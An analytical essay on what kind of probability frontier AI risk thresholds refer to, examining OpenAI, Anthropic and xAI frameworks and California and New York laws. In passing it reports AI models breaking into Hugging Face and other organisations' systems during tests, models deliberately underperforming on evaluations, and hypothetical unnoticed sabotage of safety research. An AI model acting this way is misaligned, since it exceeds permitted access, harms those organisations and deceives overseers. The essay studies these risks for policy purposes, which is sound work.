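# What kind of probability do frontier AI risk thresholds refer to?

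## What is a risk threshold, and what are the three things its probability could be?

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity must stop or become safer. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and the transport of dangerous goods have used such limits, often numerical ones, for decades. More recently, companies and lawmakers have applied the idea to frontier AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose AI systems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Company safety frameworks and laws on advanced AI now refer to "low", "acceptable" or "material" risk, and a few specify a likelihood.

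Even a likelihood as specific as 1 in 10,000 could refer to three kinds of probability, and people who write thresholds seldom say which one they mean. It could be the assessor's degree of belief, an estimate that a group of experts reaches by agreement or by pooling their judgments, or a chance that exists in the world whatever anyone thinks, as a radioactive atom has a definite chance of decaying in the next hour. A model can be under the limit on one of these meanings and over it on another.

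### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was the first paper to set out the idea in full for AI. It defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, so a risk threshold needs at least one value for each, such as a number of deaths and the maximum probability allowed for it. Regulators more often set a series of such pairs, and some lower the permitted likelihood steeply as the number of deaths rises.

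Two other kinds of threshold are easier to apply. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model calls for closer scrutiny or extra precautions. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and requires its provider to take further steps, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, but training compute is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as giving workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. This is more directly related to harm, but it still leaves out how many people would want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

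Of the three, only the risk threshold has a probability in it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, but the meaning of probability still matters for justifying those. Koessler and colleagues think a company should choose its capability thresholds by first deciding how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, a map of the pathways from a capability to a harm, and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Day to day, staff test only for the capability, but the choice of threshold depends on a probability. Anyone who defends a capability threshold as keeping risk acceptably low therefore still has to explain what "low" measures.

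Koessler and colleagues describe risk thresholds as "limits to what level of estimated risk is acceptable". Under this definition, a company compares somebody's estimate with the limit, so the threshold depends on that person's judgement.

This does not settle the question, because an estimate has to be an estimate of something. Elsewhere in the paper, Koessler and colleagues write as if there were a true level of risk that an estimate could get wrong. They call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they suggest that regulators verify companies' figures, since companies have an incentive to produce low ones. When they discuss margins of safety, they consider the case in which someone wrongly takes the risk to be below the threshold. That case is hard to make sense of if the threshold concerns only what the assessor happens to believe. The true level could be a physical chance,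 or it could be the figure that a competent assessor would have reached from the same evidence. Their list of ways to estimate likelihood (historical data, models, expert judgement) does not show which is meant, since experts can offer judgements about a frequency.

### A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year

The example used throughout is an invented threshold that allows no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a model contributes to an event killing over 1,000 people. This is lenient by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The UK's Health and Safety Commission treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances.

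Some of the threshold's terms need defining before its probability can be interpreted. "Contributes" requires a test of causation, such as whether the event would have happened without the model. The threshold must also specify whether it limits absolute risk, the whole risk a system poses, or marginal risk, the part it adds to the risk from existing systems. The event needs defining too. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether one considers a single interaction or a year of use. If people consulted the model a billion times a year, and each consultation had the same small, independent chance of leading to the disaster, that chance could be at most about 1 in 10 trillion under the yearly limit.

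The example at least specifies a year and a death toll. If the causal questions also have answers, and a company announces that its model is below the threshold, what would make that announcement true?

If the probability is a credence, meaning a particular person's or body's degree of belief, the announcement is true when the assessor's degree of belief in the disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) glossary gives two ways to interpret such a belief. In the first, the assessor should consider the disaster no more likely than drawing the only red ball at random from an urn of 10,000 balls. In the second, the probability is the price at which the assessor would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens. For a ticket that pays $10,000, that price would be $1 or less. Under both interpretations, the announcement describes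 the assessor's belief, so two assessors who disagree about the same model can both be reporting correctly. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats a subjective probability about an AI model as a statement about the assessor's beliefs given the knowledge available to them.

Taken literally, this makes the threshold rather easy to meet. An assessor who is careless, or who badly wants to release the model, can satisfy it by sincerely holding an unreasonable opinion. Most people who speak of credence in a regulatory setting probably mean something stricter, namely *evidential probability*: the credence that the available evidence would justify in a reasonable assessor, whether or not anyone holds it. This idealised form of credence still depends on a state of knowledge, so a new test result can raise or lower it even though the model has not changed. But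 an assessor can be wrong about it, because the evidence may not justify the credence they hold. The definition also leaves open whose evidence counts as available. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know about their models' capabilities and usage while governments hold intelligence about malicious actors, so the two could reason flawlessly and still arrive at different figures.

A consensus estimate is the probability given by a defined group rather than by one assessor. The announcement is true if the group agrees on a figure of at most 1 in 10,000, or if applying a stated rule to the members' separate figures, such as taking their average, gives such a figure. On this reading, the announcement has no definite meaning until someone has named the group and the rule. After that, its truth depends only on the figures the group gave, so a true announcement stays true even if every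 member later turns out to have been mistaken.

A physical chance does not depend on anyone's opinion. The Society for Risk Analysis defines a frequentist probability as the fraction of times an event would happen if the same situation recurred endlessly, and a propensity as the physical tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce such a fraction. Here, the repeated situation would be the same model going out into the same world for the same year. The announcement is true if the disaster happens in at most 1 in 10,000 of those years. The company, its critics and every expert could all believe it and be wrong. According to the Society's glossary, frequentist probabilities are generally unknown and people must estimate them.

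### A coin of unknown bias

The readings differ because there are two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in a process, and epistemic uncertainty comes from our lack of knowledge about it. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates randomness with a fair coin, whose next toss nobody can predict however long they study it. Its second example is a detector that gives false alarms. Engineers may not know the false alarm rate, but they can reduce this epistemic uncertainty by testing. Even if they knew the rate, they could not predict whether a false alarm would occur today, because that uncertainty is aleatory.

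Both kinds of probability apply to a bent coin. Suppose its physical chance of landing heads is 0.7, but nobody knows this. An assessor who has never seen it tossed, and who cannot tell which side the bend favours, has no reason to expect heads more than tails and so gives heads a credence of 0.5. The same assessor would give 0.5 for a fair coin. After seeing a thousand tosses of each, the assessor would still give about 0.5 for the fair coin but about 0.7 for the bent one.

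Now someone tosses the bent coin ten times and gets six heads, and the assessor does not bother to read the record. What credence would the record justify? If one begins by treating every possible bias between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the rules of probability give the next toss a probability of heads of

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2) = 7/12, or about 0.58.

Given the starting assumption, that is the evidential probability, and the assessor's 0.5 is lower. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the formula gives 701/1,002, just under 0.7. By then almost all of the epistemic uncertainty is gone, but the aleatory uncertainty remains, because the next toss is still as unpredictable as any toss of a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads.

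Finally, ask three experts after the first ten tosses. One has read the record and answers 0.58. Another has measured the bend and answers 0.8, and the third shrugs and answers 0.5. Their average is 0.63. If a rule forbade tossing any coin with a probability of heads above 0.6, the verdict would depend on which number the rule meant:

| What "probability" refers to | Probability of heads | Within the limit of 0.6? |
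| --- | --- | --- |
| The assessor's credence | 0.50 | Yes |
| Evidential probability after ten tosses | 0.58 | Yes |
| Consensus estimate (average of three experts) | 0.63 | No |
| Physical chance | 0.70 | No |

If the experts had agreed to use the median of their estimates instead of the average, the consensus would have been 0.58 and the coin would have passed.

These numbers don't contradict one another, although the assessor should have read the record. A person who believes in physical chances can also have a credence about the toss, which will be an average of the chances the coin might have, each weighted by how plausible it seems. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did much to develop the subjective view, made a similar connection, which an appendix to the US National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* summarises as treating probability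 as a two-sided bet about an unknown chance.

More tosses of a coin bring the numbers together, but this can't happen for the 1,000-death threshold because no such event has been recorded. Gasiola and colleagues observe that a frequentist may assign probability 0 to an event that has never occurred in the data, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief and updates it, will assign something higher. A Bayesian who began by treating every yearly chance of disaster between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, as with the coin, would need 9,998 years without a disaster to bring the figure down to 1 in 10,000. Nobody would choose that prior for a rare catastrophe, but any other prior will almost entirely determine the answer, since a few years without a disaster can barely change it.

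Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies will exploit this, a practice they call "risk hacking". A developer that equates risk with observed frequency has a reason to collect less data. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. That seems sound for a document meant to inform a regulator, but it helps less with a threshold, where someone has to decide whether the model passed or failed.

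*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more radical doubt. It holds that frontier AI involves events nobody has yet conceived of, so analysts cannot even list what they would assign probabilities to. A threshold defined by an outcome, such as "more than 1,000 people die", avoids part of this problem because the outcome is definite even if the routes to it are unknown. But the unknown routes still count towards its probability, so an assessor who adds up only the listed routes will get a figure that is too low.

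### How writers on AI risk use the word

Risk analysts have long known about the ambiguity without resolving it. Aven (2010) wrote that some in the field treat risk as dependent on the available knowledge while others treat it as existing independently of the assessor, and called the situation "chaotic". The Society for Risk Analysis, whose glossary committee Terje Aven led, concluded that one cannot meaningfully define a probability without saying which type it is. Yet Reniers and Aven (2013), in *How to define and interpret a probability in a risk and safety setting*, remarked that few papers in the field explain what their probabilities mean. Writers on AI are therefore not unusual in neglecting the distinction.

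The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, also doesn't specify which kind of probability it means. It follows Koessler and colleagues closely. Risk thresholds limit "estimated risk", and the likelihood appears "as a probability estimate", with no indication of whose estimate it is or what it estimates. The Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have empirical data and understand how things fail, and it expects risk thresholds to become more useful if robust estimation methods are developed. These remarks could refer to a frequency that developers lack the data to measure, or to credences that should be better informed, and the brief gives no reason to prefer either reading.

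Ziosi and colleagues explain in a footnote that risk management treats "likelihood" as synonymous with "probability", citing the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They contrast this with statistics, where "likelihood" means how well a given set of model parameters accounts for an outcome already observed. This helps readers avoid confusing the two uses of "likelihood", but it leaves "probability" undefined.

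ISO's definition of likelihood is deliberately broad. The final draft of its vocabulary, *Risk management* (2021), defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening", whether people determine it "objectively or subjectively", in numbers or in general terms. It gives probability and frequency as two examples of how to describe likelihood mathematically. A note explains that English speakers often take "probability" as a narrow mathematical term, and that the drafters wanted "likelihood" to have the wider meaning that equivalents of "probability" have in many other languages. This breadth suits a vocabulary that has to serve both banks and chemical plants. For the 1,000-death threshold, a company could therefore correctly report 1 in 20,000 as a "likelihood" whether the figure was one manager's hunch, a panel's average or a measured rate.

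## What do the companies' own safety frameworks mean by "low" or "acceptable" risk?

AI companies set out their limits in frontier safety frameworks, policies that describe which dangers a company watches for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve of these and described their shared purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

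OpenAI and Anthropic give numbers for severity or capability but describe likelihood only in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one sign that AI is dramatically accelerating research is progress at double the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help. For likelihood, OpenAI will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic wants catastrophic risks to stay "reliably low". A risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood, so these frameworks quantify at most one of the two.

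### A limit that really is a frequency

A company can set a firm numerical limit on something it can count. For example, xAI, which develops the Grok models, has set numerical limits on how often a model may answer restricted queries, which are requests it should refuse. Suppose the limit is 1 in 20, and a model answers 30 of 1,000 restricted queries in a test, or 3%. Allowing for sampling error, its long-run rate on similar queries is probably between about 2% and 4%, so it passes. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Someone has to decide what counts as an answer, but after that the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

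This is a physical chance, but of the model answering rather than of a disaster, so comparing 1 in 20 with the invented threshold's 1 in 10,000 doesn't show that xAI's kind of limit is 500 times as lax. To get from the answer rate to a yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, an analyst would need to know how many people who intend to kill ask, whether the answers would help them, and what else might stop them. A model that answers only one restricted query in a thousand could still help someone kill, while one that answers half of them uselessly could contribute to no deaths. Koessler and colleagues made the same complaint about capability thresholds.

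Even the chance that a determined user gets an answer can differ a lot from the measured rate. If every attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get at least one answer with probability

1 − (19/20)^20, or about 64%.

Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse one wording every time, and a trick that works once may keep working. The answer rate also depends on which queries the tester chose, and people trying to bypass the refusals will choose different ones. Like a capability threshold, a limit on the answer rate is therefore a useful, checkable stand-in for risk, but someone still has to say how much risk remains when a model meets it.

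### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. For a model with Critical capability, it also requires such safeguards during development.

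To minimise a risk is to make it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" must mean that OpenAI would stop at some level above zero. The phrase does not specify that level or what it measures. More helpfully, OpenAI also commits to evaluating "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" once a model is in use, taking its safeguards into account.

This likelihood has to be something that OpenAI's decision-makers could be wrong about, so it can't simply be what they believe. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. In practice, then, OpenAI releases a model when these people think the risk is small enough. But a slick presentation could lower their credence in severe harm as effectively as a better safeguard, and nobody would describe the presentation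 as minimising the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI seems to refer to a physical chance when it describes the danger of a High biological or chemical capability as a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of terror events. Attacks per year can be counted, at least afterwards. However, past counts can't help much with the harms that OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability require. These harms must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused them at that scale or cost without frontier AI, using the tools of, say, 2021. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized". There may still be a physical chance of such an attack, but OpenAI has to estimate it from evidence other than past frequencies, which makes the estimate hard to distinguish from an evidential probability.

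The consensus reading has less support. OpenAI draws on outside experts and has an advisory group, so several people's judgements go into each decision. But leaders can reject the group's recommendations, so these don't amount to an agreed probability or a rule for computing one.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote in a separate document on its legal obligations that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August it announced a rewrite of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had concluded that its coming Astra model "may have reached" the Critical level for cyberattacks, and had paused work on it. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

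Astra either had the capability or did not, but OpenAI did not know which, and it acted because it could not rule the capability out. So although the framework defines the threshold by what a model can do, OpenAI applied it according to what the company knew. For models that might deliberately underperform on tests, the framework similarly includes the option of using a conservative upper bound on what the model could really do. Neither case shows what "sufficiently" means, since both concern capability, but in both, uncertainty about the model is a reason for more caution.

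### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Some wording in Anthropic's policy looks more promising. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. It uses similar wording for other dangers.

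Such an argument is close to what safety engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for use in a particular setting. A company has to decide both how safe the system must be and how good the argument must be, and it could be strict about one and lax about the other. In Anthropic's sentence, "significantly more likely" sets the standard for safety and "strong" sets the standard for the argument.

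The two can come apart numerically. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a model's yearly chance of contributing to the 1,000-death event is 1 in 100,000, but thinks there is a 5% possibility that the chance is 1 in 100. If a strong argument is one that justifies 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, the model passes. But the assessor's overall credence in the disaster is

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/100, or about 1 in 2,000,

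which is five times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% possibility that the argument allowed the assessor to leave aside. A strong argument that the chance is low is therefore a different requirement from a low credence, and can be much weaker.

"More likely" also needs a baseline for comparison. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing its models' *absolute* risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace and leave the world less safe. The sentences about strong arguments are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet several of them but does not commit to following them if other developers don't.

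Anthropic's risk reports accordingly assess both marginal and absolute risk. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), marginal risk has its usual meaning, but absolute risk is the risk that the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This definition is unusual because it concerns an imaginary industry. Suppose other companies' models create a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of the 1,000-death event, and Anthropic's add 1 in 100,000. Anthropic's marginal risk is then a tenth of the limit. But if an industry of developers like Anthropic would have a 1 in 8,000 chance, Anthropic's absolute risk is over the limit. No one can observe a frequency for an industry that doesn't exist, but one could still attribute a physical tendency to it, or hold a credence conditional on its existing.

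The best evidence for a physical reading is in what Anthropic's policy says about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on aims or reasoning its developers would reject. It says a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that results in "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a global catastrophe later on. In explaining what evidence a developer might offer, Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean *unnoticed* sabotage. These odds can therefore rise substantially without anyone noticing, which a credence can't do. If an AI system secretly falsified the results of safety research, the researchers might even become more confident in their models. The evidential probability of a catastrophe could fall too, since a reasonable assessor who relied on the false results would find them reassuring. So "odds", at least in the quoted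 sentence, must mean something that does not depend on what Anthropic knows.

Someone who doubts that one-off catastrophes have physical chances could read the odds as the probability a better-informed observer would give. This observer would know about the sabotage and would raise their probability when it happened. This reading is defensible, but it means that the available evidence includes things nobody at the company has found.

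Anthropic recognizes that people will also disagree about what counts as "strong". It warns that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but it doesn't specify what kind of probability they should look for.

### What Anthropic's ratings measure

Anthropic also grades the danger from its own models, which shows how it uses "low" in practice. The wording goes back to October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to later catastrophes. In its first full report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk for its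 Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated much the same danger "low", under the heading "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions by deployed models | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by its models | Very low but not negligible |
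| April 2026 | Misalignment, with Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

Anthropic introduces the February report as an evaluation of risk "in light of what we know" about its models and safeguards, and sums up with "We currently believe that risks are low". The first phrase is the language of evidential probability, and the second is the language of credence. Because "we" is a company, some process must have turned many employees' opinions into one rating. But a consensus estimate would require a defined group and a rule for pooling its members' opinions, and the phrase identifies neither.

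The February report gives one of its few numbers about likelihood in a pair of footnotes. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example 50% or more, and reasons that the expected harm from such sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophes themselves. If a catastrophe has probability *p* and does harm *H*, its expected harm is *pH*, and a 50% increase in *p* adds 0.5*pH*, whether *p* is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. Anthropic can therefore rank dangers without committing itself to a value of *p*, so the footnotes don't show whether a model's risk is under 1 in 10,000.

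In August, Anthropic gave its reasoning a more mathematical form. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the scheme. Risk is the expected total of catastrophic harm that misaligned behaviour causes and safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic splits most of it into three parts: misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across a wide range of situations (*pervasive*), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones (*context-dependent*). For each part,

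risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent.

Anthropic rates the factors in words. For known misalignment, it rates the probability as high, because it has seen examples, and the other two factors as low. For pervasive misalignment, it rates the probability as very low and the unprevented share as "somewhat low".

The formula makes the argument easier to follow, since a critic can say which factor they dispute. But the factors are described in words, so the result depends on which numbers a reader assigns to them. Suppose, in the second part, that any harm the safeguards miss would be the 1,000-death event within a year. If "very low" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat low" means 3 in 10, the product is 3 in 1,000, or 30 times the limit. If "very low" instead means 1 in 10,000, the product is 3 in 100,000, well below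 the limit. Two readers could therefore agree with every word of Anthropic's assessment and still disagree about whether the model meets the threshold. The formula also yields an expected harm rather than the probability of one specified event, so a small chance of a huge disaster can give the same result as a larger chance of a smaller one.

Even without numbers, we can tell what kind of probability some of the factors are. For example, Anthropic called unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" in two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2, which already existed when it assessed them. Anthropic defined misalignment as a "latent property" of a model's computation that need not be observable, in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On this definition, either the models had pervasive misalignment in July 2026 or they did not. "Very unlikely"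 therefore described Anthropic's own uncertainty, much like a person's uncertainty about a coin that has landed under a cup.

The probability could still be read as a physical chance if it applied to the training process. If Anthropic trained a thousand models in the same way, perhaps some fraction of them would turn out misaligned. Anthropic reasons a little like this when it rates pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models. But it also gives three other grounds. It rates pervasive misalignment "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, "somewhat unlikely" given the training that Mythos 5 and Model 2 actually went through, and "unlikely given our alignment assessment". From all four grounds together, it concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

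That only makes sense for evidential probability. A state of affairs can't have four physical chances at once, but it can have a different evidential probability on each of four bodies of evidence, and a lower one on all four combined. If two independent findings are each five times as likely with an aligned model as with a misaligned one, together they divide the odds of misalignment by 25. The reduction is smaller if the findings share a weakness, as Anthropic's do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if the models were good at concealing what they were doing.

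### From "very low" to "low"

We can test these readings against Anthropic's explanation for the August rating. Based on its claims, Anthropic considered the risk from the kinds of misalignment it had analysed "very low". But in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, it assessed the risk "to be only low due to increased uncertainty", and did so "in an abundance of caution".

If risk is a physical chance, this inference is bad. A bent coin does not become more likely to land heads when someone loses the record of its past tosses. An assessor who knows less about a physical chance should report a wider range of possible values. They can add that the true value may be higher than they thought, but they have no grounds for saying it has gone up. If risk is a credence or an evidential probability, the inference can be good.

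Anthropic may have raised the rating because it had learned something bad about its models, and not merely because it had become less sure of itself. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the higher rating. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases, and another that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those two faults are directly relevant to how likely a model is to do something worse.

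The reply is right about the incidents, but it doesn't rescue the physical reading, because evidence about a chance can raise a credence without raising the chance. Take the 1,000-death threshold again. An assessor starts out 99% sure that a company's safety arguments are sound, in which case the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000. If they are flawed, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Weighting the two possibilities gives a credence of about 1 in 50,000, well inside the limit. Then some incidents come to light that the assessor considers ten times as likely if the arguments are flawed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw rises to

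(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1), or about 9%,

and the credence in a disaster rises to about 1 in 9,900, just over the limit. The assessor is less certain than before, and for that very reason gives a figure five times as high. The physical chance was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 all along.

More uncertainty tends to raise the credence in a rare disaster, because a tiny probability has much more room to rise than to fall. If the assessor had also begun to suspect that the true chance was only 1 in 10 million, that could have lowered the credence by at most 1 in 100,000, whereas the suspicion that it is 1 in 1,000 can raise the credence a hundredfold. More uncertainty does not raise every credence. For example, the credence that a coin of unknown bias will land heads stays at 0.5.

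Part of Anthropic's evidence came from outside the company. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic became less confident in one of its grounds, the one about models that researchers had trained to misbehave, after an OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had already trained Mythos 5, so the break-in could not have changed it, but it could reasonably change people's beliefs about it.

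Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. In August it discovered transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. So when Anthropic rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" in February, one incident of this kind had already happened without the company knowing. If the ratings are estimates of a physical chance, the February one may have been too low from the start, in which case some of the change in August was a correction. But the February rating could still have been right as a statement of what Anthropic's evidence supported at the time.

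The physical chance may well have risen too. Between February and August, Anthropic's most capable models went from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 and Model 2, and the company was using the newer ones heavily for its own work. The April wording, "higher than for previous models", reads naturally as comparing how dangerous different models are. Readers cannot tell from a single grade how much of a change in it comes from more dangerous models, how much from better information about them, and how much from doubts about the tests.

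The tests were a separate source of doubt. In the same August report, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2's ability to automate research than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This sort of uncertainty can grow just because a model gets full marks. A test being too easy doesn't change the physical chance of a catastrophe, but it should raise an evidential probability if the test was what justified a low figure. Some outside criticism of the ratings has also been about the evidence. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for automated research, which is different from saying that the rating was false.

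In February, Anthropic stated its uncertainty separately from the risk level, rating the danger of novel chemical and biological weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". This format suits someone estimating a physical chance, who has a best guess and a margin of error. It would also suit an assessor who wants to warn that new evidence could easily change their credence. In August, Anthropic instead adjusted the risk level for misalignment to account for its uncertainty. Under a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the two formats could lead to different decisions. An assessor who reports "1 in 50,000, but with substantial uncertainty" has passed the model, while one who includes the uncertainty in the estimate may have to report 1 in 9,900, which is above the threshold.

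The phrase "in an abundance of caution" also complicates the credence reading. If the evidence justifies "low", reporting "low" isn't cautious, so the phrase suggests that Anthropic's real estimate was "very low" and that it added a safety margin. Mowshowitz thinks "low" was simply correct. Even if he accepted each of the claims, he would want "low" because the whole model of the risk might be wrong. He also points out that Anthropic rated one component, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the words mean the same thing throughout the report, the overall risk was at least "low" before any allowance for uncertainty.

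## What do laws, codes and bills mean by "probability", "material risk" and "unreasonable risk"?

Like the companies' own frameworks, laws on frontier AI rarely give numbers for likelihood. They use adjectives instead, mainly "foreseeable", "material" and "unreasonable", which judges have long applied in cases about accidents, products and share prices. In those cases, the adjectives refer to what a reasonable person would have concluded from the evidence at the time. This is evidential probability, rather than the developer's private belief or a physical chance. EU law fits this reading less well, because its definition of risk seems to treat probability as a property of the AI model.

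### "Foreseeable and material" in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute to" more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill quotes the definition.

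According to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Goodwin paraphrases the central phrase as a risk that using the model "could cause" the harm, but the Act uses "will". The difference matters because almost any capable model *could* contribute to 50 deaths, while the risk that it *will* is a matter of probability.

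New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. Neither law caps the risk. Both require large developers to publish their own approach to setting thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A company could therefore adopt the limit of 1 in 10,000 or set no number.

SB 53 defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material", so a court would probably look at how other areas of law use them. A model might have a hidden flaw that no available test could have revealed, so that its physical chance of contributing to the 1,000-death event is 1 in 100 a year but the evidence supports only 1 in 100,000. Lawyers would not normally call the 1-in-100 risk foreseeable. If a developer sincerely puts the risk at 1 in a million because it ignored test results that would justify 1 in 1,000, the 1-in-1,000 risk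 is still foreseeable.

Foreseeability also helps determine whose evidence counts. Courts generally count what the developer knew and what it would have learned from reasonable enquiries, so a developer can't make a risk unforeseeable by declining to test for it. But secret government intelligence about a terrorist plot would not usually count against a company that had no way of getting it.

A "material" risk must also be big enough to matter to a reasonable person. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell shareholders, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on balancing its "indicated probability" against its magnitude. An indicated probability is the probability the evidence points to. On the same approach, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths could be material even though the same chance of a broken window is not.

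The evidential reading makes better sense of SB 53, although the word "foreseeable" gives some support to a physical one. Calling a risk foreseeable seems to imply that the risk already exists and that somebody could notice it. SB 53 would then cover physical chances, but only those that a reasonable developer could have seen coming. The two readings give different results when the evidence points to a danger that doesn't exist. Suppose tests suggest that a model can design a deadly virus, but the virus would never work because the design contains an error that nobody has spotted. The evidence makes the risk foreseeable and material, while the physical chance is close to zero. On the physical reading, the developer had no catastrophic risk to manage, although it could not have known that. This fits poorly with the purpose of SB 53, which is to make developers assess and manage risks beforehand.

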